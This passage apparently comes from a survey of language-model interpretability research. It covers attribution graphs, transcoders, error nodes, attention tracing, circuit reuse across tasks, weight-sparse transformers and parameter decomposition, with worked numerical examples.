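Training reduces the gap between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real output $y^\ell$, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at an average token. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

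1. *Build a replacement model.* The researchers run the original model with the transcoder's reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts.
2. *Correct it for one prompt.* They add back whatever the reconstructions got wrong on this prompt, and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. On this prompt, the corrected model's output is now exactly that of the original.
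3. *Compute the edges.* The effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits.
4. *Prune.* They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the prediction.
5. *Group.* They combine features that play similar roles on the prompt into "supernodes".
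6. *Intervene.* They change the features in the original model and check whether the results fit the graph.

Once attention is fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds, so the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 3. If the only other edge contributes −1, the "Texas" feature receives an input of 2.

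Pruning requires a measure of influence along whole paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I .$$

If "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 40% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes.

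### What the Dallas graph shows

Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths in the Dallas graph. One runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to "say Austin" features, which promote the word "Austin". The other runs from "capital" features to "say a capital" features and then to the same "say Austin" features. The graph also shows a more direct association alongside this two-step reasoning.

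The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about the state containing Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Like changing "Nathan" to "Nora" in the induction circuit, this swap tests what information the intermediate step carries as well as whether the answer depends on it.

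Some of the other agreement between graphs and experiments is less informative. When the researchers intervene, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer are guaranteed to match the direct effects in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

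### Error nodes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The corrections in step 2 appear in the graph as error nodes, one for each layer and token position. An error node affects later features but has no inputs of its own, so a trace that reaches one stops there. The reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The share of a graph lost to error nodes can be larger, because errors accumulate along a path.

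Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure this loss. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that can be traced back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, a path with two links retains 64% of the influence and a path with three retains 51%, so the replacement score should be lower. Using a separate transcoder for each layer makes paths longer, and the scores for the same prompt were then 0.78 and 0.37.

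On some prompts, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. Haiku refused a malware request that a user had disguised with scrambled capital letters, but the graph could not show why, because nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

Pruning also makes a graph less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87 at the loosest pruning setting. Stricter settings left 137 nodes (0.83), 55 nodes (0.70) and 27 nodes (0.58). The score falls steadily, so no obvious cutoff separates the circuit from the background. Single-prompt graphs, like circuits selected for a task, have a long tail of components that each contribute a little.

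Even a graph without errors could describe the wrong mechanism, because the transcoder learns to match the MLP outputs and might compute them differently. The evidence is mixed. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated well with the effect of ablating the first in the original model (rank correlation 0.72). But when the researchers disturbed the original model and the transcoder-based model in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later and then diverged substantially over further layers.

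### Features without a single location

A cross-layer feature reads from one layer but writes to many. In the original model, its output corresponds to contributions from several MLP blocks, so someone who wants to suppress the feature has to choose a range of layers rather than remove one part.

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs easier to read. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in layer 1. But the cross-layer graph also lost an interaction visible in the per-layer graph, where "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced one another over several layers. If this reinforcement also occurs in the original model, the simpler graph omits part of the model's mechanism. A compact circuit in the replacement model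 is therefore poor evidence that the original circuit is compact.

### Who decides what goes into a supernode

People make the boxes in a simplified diagram, such as "Texas", by grouping features together. In the acronym example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter, "D", matters on this prompt. The same grouping might be useless on a prompt about electronics.

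Researchers need to group features into supernodes because a single feature is often narrower than the concept they want to discuss. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A "say during" supernode would therefore contain different features on different prompts. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew.

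Two teams have automated this step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each unit by the input words that drive it and the output words it promotes, then cluster units with similar profiles across a set of prompts. The clusters depend on measured effects, but the researchers still choose how many to make. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group features using short descriptions of them, which avoids one to two hours of manual work per graph. Another model then used each group's description to recognise text that activates the group, and scored roughly 82% with both automatic and human groups.

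The procedure found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. This suggests that the groups aren't arbitrary, and people don't have to form them by hand. But the procedure doesn't take into account each feature's layer, token position or connections, so it would group two features with similar meanings even if they never interacted. So a supernode is a category of features, and calling it a module would require further evidence.

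### Tracing circuits through neurons

Error nodes and cross-layer features come from the transcoder, so researchers can avoid both by using the model's own neurons as nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found circuits about a hundred times smaller when they used neurons' activations before an MLP block's second matrix, instead of the coordinates of the block's final output, where that matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Many had thought that circuits of neurons would be too large to be useful, but the paper argues that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the output coordinates.

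Another change was to estimate importance with RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor it applied on the prompt being studied. For example, if a neuron's nonlinear function turned 2 into 1.76, RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.88. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is comparable to circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

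For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. These groups matched the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" could alter the top answer.

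Each neuron has an exact location, but neurons grouped under one label can still be many layers apart. The two "Texas" neurons, for example, are in layers 6 and 21. The labels also depend on the prompt, since one of the "Dallas" neurons mainly responds to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". Removing the transcoder therefore eliminates the error nodes, but researchers still have to decide which neurons belong together.

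Circuits can be much smaller in a model designed to keep them small. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight neurons per layer fire at each token. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer could reproduce at least 95% of the probability of the model's answer, and the median was 12. In a further example, the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", and 11 neurons were enough. Ablating these 11 still left "eat" with a fifth of its original probability, so the circuit did not include everything that supported the answer.

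### Bringing attention back in

Because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, they leave out QK circuits. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the original graph showed only that features for the first "Sally" promoted the second. Ameisen and colleagues say that on many prompts this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

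Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. They expand attention scores much as Elhage and colleagues did, but with features in place of the outputs of heads. If $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the features' activations at the query and key positions, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, the attention score is

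$$\sum_{i,j} q_i\, k_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j ,$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each product shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph. To keep this manageable, they use sparse autoencoders at every layer in place of transcoders, but as a result the effects that pass through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

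On the Sally prompt, the important heads responded to "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the first "Sally". When the researchers removed these features from the heads' input there, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This effect required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, possibly because later heads compensate for earlier ones.

The method also revealed unexpected steps. To answer whether a banana is yellow, the model used some heads that attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and others that did so when it didn't. It did not seem to work out the colour first and then compare. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' input was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with fixed attention would have left out the comparison and so put the circuit's boundary in the wrong place.

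Attention is still difficult to trace. Positions compete for a head's attention weight, and Kamath and colleagues can't yet automatically find the features that kept a head from attending to other positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the problem by training a model to use fewer attention connections. In one example, five connections between tokens carried 80% of the influence of "large" features on the answer "small". *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image generator, still holds attention fixed and leaves explaining it to future research.

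### Families of circuits for one task

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace circuits through attention instead. Their method, ACC++, begins with the components that directly affect the answer. For each head involved, it splits the QK matrix into pairs of directions along which the head can receive information. A "signal" is the output of one earlier component along one such direction. ACC++ removes the most important signals until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that produced those signals. It doesn't need a replacement model or a contrasting prompt.

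Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that a model answered correctly, then clustered the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families. One came from prompts in which the right answer is the first name, such as "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", and the other came from prompts with the first two names reversed. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits formed more families, which depended on the wording of the sentence.

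The two families in GPT-2 small share many components. Both use head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers from the original IOI circuit, but the signals that guide its attention are very different. A circuit diagram that only lists heads would not show this difference. When the answer is the second name, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the answer is the first name, that mark can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive.

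*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small. But in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), both orders fell into the same cluster in versions of Qwen and Llama, while most passive sentences fell into another. The methods differ as well as the models, but the results make it hard to argue that IOI has one natural set of subtypes.

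The tracing method can even change which steps a trace contains. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. In their account, a head in layer 18 attends to geographic associations at "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt, with no "Texas" step. Patel and colleagues studied the same model with transcoders and almost always found the intermediate state. The two results may be compatible, because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send its signal, and a "Texas" step could lie in that untraced part. But neither trace alone is a complete record of what the model did.

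### Whether a task has a circuit of its own

One could conclude that only single-prompt circuits are real, and that a circuit for a task is just a summary of many of them. Each forward pass is an actual sequence of causes and effects, while a researcher decides which prompts make up a task. A summary can also combine components that no single prompt uses together. If half the prompts depend on heads P and Q, and the other half on P and R, a circuit selected for its average effect might contain all three heads. The failure to find a "say during" feature supports this view, as does Li and Subramani's finding that circuits for different inputs to the same task share few neurons, even though they share many heads and MLP blocks.

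The main counterargument is that the weights don't change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculated fixed connections between transcoder features and found that features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for numbers ending in 5. These connections exist before anyone enters a sum, so they aren't a summary of past runs, and they support predictions about sums that nobody has traced.

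Fixed connections can't settle the matter alone, because many of them are interference. Two features may have a strong connection but never be active together, in which case the connection has no effect on anything the model does. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the connection $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij} .$$

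If two features are never active together, the result is zero. The averages come from a particular collection of text, so the filtered connections partly summarize the model's behavior on that text. The filter can also hide a connection through which one feature suppresses another, since the two would rarely be active together.

A better test is whether a circuit found on some prompts predicts what an intervention will do on others, since there would be no reason to expect this if the circuit were only a summary. Arora and colleagues found a "say a capital" neuron in the Dallas circuit and changed its activation on all 50 of their questions about state capitals. On most of them, changing this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence for a shared step, though not for a whole shared circuit.

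For IOI in GPT-2 small, the evidence favours one circuit for each name order over a single circuit for the task. The two orders share components, but a description that covers both has to leave out how the name mover finds the right name. A direct test would be to transfer the "second item in a pair" signal to a prompt where the answer comes first. If the two orders use different mechanisms, the name mover should then attend to the wrong name.

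## Evidence for and against circuits as modules

A step that recurs across prompts, like the "say a capital" neuron in the Dallas circuit, could be a module, but recurrence alone doesn't make it one. Every program on a computer uses the power supply, and knowing this reveals nothing about how any one program works. The full definition of a module (stronger interactions inside than outside, a narrow interface and a function of its own) suggests four tests for a set of parts:

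- *Density.* The parts interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the network, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.
- *Recurrence.* The same parts do the job on different examples.
- *Confined damage.* Removing the parts harms one function and leaves others intact.
- *Separability.* The parts still do their job when someone isolates them or uses them for another task.

Most studies apply only one or two of these tests, which is one reason they seem to disagree.

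### Clusters and masks

Some early work looked for modules without choosing a behaviour first. Filan and colleagues applied the density test in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They treated a network as a graph in which the neurons are nodes and the weights give the strength of the edges. A clustering algorithm divided the neurons into $k$ groups, and the researchers then calculated the normalised cut,

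$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)} .$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the edge weights at every neuron in the group. Suppose four neurons, A, B, C and D, form a ring. Edges AB and CD have weight 9, and edges BC and DA have weight 1. Grouping A with B and C with D gives a cut of 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If all four edges had weight 5, the same grouping would give a cut of 1.

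A network might have a low cut just because a few of its weights are very large. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) therefore compared each trained network with 50 networks made by shuffling its weights within each layer. If the trained network has a much lower cut than the shuffled ones, the difference must be due to how its weights are arranged, not only to their sizes.

Even a clear result on this test does not show whether the groups have a function. The networks tested were multilayer perceptrons and image classifiers, in which most parts have no direct connection. In a transformer, the residual stream allows far more connections that could cross a boundary between groups.

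Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber began with function instead, in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). They froze a trained network and learned a mask for one of its tasks, which multiplies each weight $w_i$ by a value $b_i$ of 0 or 1. A penalty on each weight kept encourages the mask to keep only those needed for the task. They then inverted the mask, which deletes those weights and restores all the others. If the deleted weights are a module for that task alone, the inverted network should fail at it and still perform the other task.

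This is a test of confined damage. Faithfulness and completeness can't replace it, because both concern a single task.

### Circuits with parts in common

Li and Subramani summarise three later studies that compared circuits for different tasks in transformers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found that related sequence-continuation tasks share a sub-circuit. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found that similar string-editing operations had overlapping circuits. They also combined circuits to represent more complex operations.

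If 78% of the heads in the IOI circuit also serve another task, the circuit as a whole is not a module for IOI. But a smaller group of heads inside it could be a module that both tasks use, much as two programs can call the same subroutine. Work by Mondorf and colleagues comes closest to testing separability, since one of the main things people expect of modules is that they can be recombined.

Two tasks may also share parts because every task needs them. Li and Subramani argue that the earlier studies didn't distinguish this from a shared algorithm. An overlap of 78% is good evidence of a shared algorithm only if unrelated tasks overlap much less.

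### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani designed a study to tell these cases apart by testing both recurrence and confined damage. Their six tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, IOI, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, answering easy science exam questions, and answering hard ones. The models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

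For each task, they took 1,000 examples and used EAP-IG to find the most important 10% of nodes on each one. Call this set $C_i$ for example $i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these sets. Reuse measures how much of a typical example's circuit the task circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|} .$$

If eight of the ten nodes in an example's circuit belong to the task circuit, that example contributes 80%. Random selection would give a score of practically zero, because a node with a one-in-ten chance of selection would almost never appear in half of 1,000 sets.

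To measure specificity, the researchers set a circuit's outputs to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss of accuracy on task $A$ when they ablate the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits separately lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is only 2 points, so the "addition circuit" is hardly more important to addition than the others are on average.

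They also compared each ablation with ablating a random set of the same size and composition from outside the circuit. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost relative to the random ablation, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The table gives results for both attribution methods they used, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Nodes and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
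| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks pass the recurrence test but fail the test of confined damage, while circuits made of neurons do the reverse. The contrast remains when outputs are set to average values instead of zero, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

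Part of the result for heads and MLP blocks follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 heads and MLP blocks, 26 of them MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 nodes. EAP-IG selected almost only MLP blocks. Any two tasks then have nearly the same circuit, and a model without most of its MLP blocks can do very little, so the damage can hardly be specific to one task. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the Llama and Qwen models heads made up at least half of every task's circuit, and the average gap was still between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

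The measure also has a floor because accuracy can't fall below zero. If two ablations both destroy a task completely, the gap between them is zero even if one circuit is more specialised than the other. This problem affects smaller circuits less. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of heads and MLP blocks, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

### Addition and other exceptions

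Addition also stood out when Li and Subramani looked for task-specific parts inside the overlapping circuits. They used only the nodes that appeared on every example of a task, and divided each pair of circuits into a shared core and the parts exclusive to each task. For every task except addition, ablating the shared core did the most damage. Ablating the parts exclusive to one task usually hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more. But ablating the parts exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This is the closest any circuit in the study comes to being a module, although a 25% loss on other tasks is still considerable.

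The IOI circuit was an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating it left accuracy on IOI unchanged. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that appeared on at least half of the IOI prompts also had no effect on accuracy. But ablating each prompt's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. Selecting parts because they recur across prompts can therefore miss the ones that determine the answer.

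The same experiment tested whether features are a better unit than neurons for finding modules. Average reuse in this model was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with more than 90% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. The specificity gaps for features and neurons were almost equal, at 28.3% and 29.7% of the model's original accuracy. Feature circuits needed only about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits. Addition again stood out, with reuse rising from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. A dictionary four times as large did not raise reuse on the three tasks the researchers checked. Features therefore give a shorter description than neurons, but on most tasks that description is not much more stable. The result is preliminary because it comes from a single model.

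### Whether shared parts count against modules

In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, as induction heads do when there is nothing to copy. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, often to the tokens that matter, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in IOI sentences. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and attends especially to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery, and leave the MLP blocks for future work.

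They also suggest that this reuse may be a strength. A model that applies the same retrieval operation in many contexts can probably handle new tasks better than one with a separate circuit for each.

This matters for the test of confined damage, because a module's function need not match the task a researcher chose. A computer's power supply is a separate part with a clear function, yet removing it stops every program. Similarly, the head that finds digits and names could belong to a module whose function is to find relevant tokens. A fair test would ablate the head and compare tasks that need this operation with tasks that don't. The study's results are therefore strong evidence against each task having its own module of heads and MLP blocks, but only weak evidence against modules for more general operations.

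There is also little sign that a task's circuit settles into a fixed set of parts during training. Li and Subramani tracked reuse in OLMo-2-1B, a model with public training checkpoints, counting only nodes that appeared on at least 95% of examples. Reuse was 44–67% across tasks within the first 32 billion tokens, and later fell to 0–26% for most of the main training run.

### Grammar and reasoning

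Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a larger division, between whole families of tasks. They took the hypothesis from Mahowald and colleagues, who had proposed that language models might reason better if they kept grammar separate from other abilities, as the human brain appears to. Formal tasks require correct linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, while functional tasks require abilities such as reasoning or world knowledge. The researchers found circuits for five tasks of each kind in five models.

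The first analysis compared the circuits' components and connections. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, as the hypothesis predicts. But formal circuits didn't overlap especially strongly with each other, so there was no single region for grammar.

They also tested separability by measuring cross-task faithfulness, which is how well a circuit for one task performs another when the rest of the model is ablated. This test did show a division between formal and functional circuits, as each kind did better on other tasks of its own type than on tasks of the other type.

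Formal tasks may therefore share mechanisms even though their circuits have mostly different parts. This is some support for a functional division between the two families, but not for a grammar module that someone could locate and remove. Hanna and colleagues compared connections as well as components, and two circuits can include the same MLP block while using different connections to it, so the low overlap need not contradict Li and Subramani's results.

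### Training a model to have small circuits

The best examples of compact circuits come from models trained to have them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so training favored representations that did not spread one concept over many dimensions.

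The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could keep the loss at 0.15 with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The nodes were as small as single neurons, attention channels and reads from the residual stream. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Deleting a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on the task.

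The string-closing circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as a key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the other neuron's output to the end of the string, and this determines which closing mark the model predicts.

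This circuit is small enough to understand completely, and it is necessary and sufficient for its task. But it fits the density criterion for a module less well. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A circuit that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 edges. Some of those edges may be too weak to matter, so the count isn't decisive, but even a model built for small circuits doesn't isolate them from the rest of the network.

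Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether ablating a single weight does confined damage, without choosing tasks in advance. They ablated a weight, found the text on which the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the added loss this removed. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and the loss is still 0.002 too high after this restoration, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of the text, accounted for at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

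On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed the test. In a second pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 0.4% passed. Sparse training produces a larger share of weights with an identifiable use, but most of the nonzero weights still fail the test.

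Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they expect that nobody will train a leading model this way. In more complex tasks, the sparse models still spread concepts partly over nodes that also had other functions.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for modules in a model after ordinary training. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, researchers should look for them there and not only in the activations. The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), divided a network's weights into components that add up to the original, with only a few active on any input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so later versions used smaller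 pieces.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied such a method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It works as follows:

1. *Split each weight matrix.* They write the matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta ,$$

where each piece $u_c v_c^{\top}$ reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

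2. *Predict importance.* A second network gives each piece a score $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position.
3. *Weaken the unimportant pieces.* The method multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with a score of 1 has to stay, while a piece with a score of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full.
4. *Train the decomposition.* The model's predictions should stay the same for random choices of these numbers and also for choices that an adversarial search finds to be the most damaging. At the same time, as few pieces as possible should be important.

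The adversarial search in step 4 guards against fake modules. A decomposition could contain a separate component for every text in the training data, each fitted to reproduce the model's output on that text and labeled important only there. These components would reconstruct every output perfectly without using anything about the model's inner workings. Such a decomposition fails because the search can switch the unimportant components back on in any combination, and they interfere with the right one and ruin the output.

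Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 pieces in use across the model, about 205 of which mattered at an average token position. When the model ran with only the pieces whose importance exceeded 0.5, its loss rose from 2.71 to 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% of its training. The decomposition therefore captures much, but far from all, of what the model does.

The pieces found by the decomposition rarely correspond to individual attention heads. In the second layer, one piece in the query weights and one in the key weights together produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing their interaction destroyed this attention in all of them. A conventional circuit diagram would probably single out the head that attends most strongly to the previous token. If there is a module here, it spans parts of several heads, which is a serious problem for any test that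 ablates whole heads.

A component could also span several layers, since the method lets researchers cluster pieces from different matrices. But Bushnaq and colleagues rarely clustered pieces in their analyses, because single pieces were usually interpretable. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for components that cross heads than for components that cross layers.

The researchers tried one targeted edit, on a piece that mattered when the model was completing an emoticon. By changing this piece's output, they made the model predict "o" there. Standard fine-tuning on 947 examples better balanced the intended change against side effects elsewhere. Fine-tuning on only ten examples did better on nearby text but worse on other text. The researchers call the example cherry-picked because few pieces seemed to handle emoticons, and those pieces did little else. The edit shows that changing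 one piece of an ordinary model can change one function, but not how often this would work.

### Discovered or produced

The training constraint shapes the circuits in weight-sparse models, since dense models with the same loss have much larger ones. The sparse circuits could still show how ordinary models compute. The bracket-counting circuit averages a signal over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This suggests that the two kinds of model use similar algorithms, but a dense model could use the same algorithm without having separate parts for it.

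Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. So the dense model represents the type of mark in a form that researchers can manipulate. But Gao's team had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, and the experiment doesn't show that the dense model computes this information in a separate place.

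Korznikov and colleagues took an MLP block with specialised neurons from their sparse model and trained a smaller dense block to imitate it. Each neuron in the dense block mixed about 150 of the original ones. A network can therefore carry out much the same specialised steps without dedicating neurons to any of them. One could still call these steps functional modules, but damage to a single neuron would affect many of them.

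Parameter decomposition constrains the analysis without changing the model, so the method may create the pieces it reports. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders given larger dictionaries used almost all the extra features. This is good evidence that the decomposition responds to something in the model, because if the pieces were mainly a product of the method's capacity, more capacity should have produced more of them.

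The adversarial test, which searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, gave a less favourable result. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a perfect score may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference that never matter in practice. They don't have a satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough. They also assume from the start that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, so the finding that only a few pieces matter at a time is partly a result of the method's design.

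Other decompositions of ordinary models show more clearly that the circuits found depend on the method. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, without training a replacement network. Their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or from a variant of Bushnaq and colleagues' method, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. But a dense matrix can be factorised in many ways, and this factorisation has few connections because the researchers required it to. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, address this lack of uniqueness by tying each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrated their method on Qwen3 8B and used it to recover mechanisms behind IOI.

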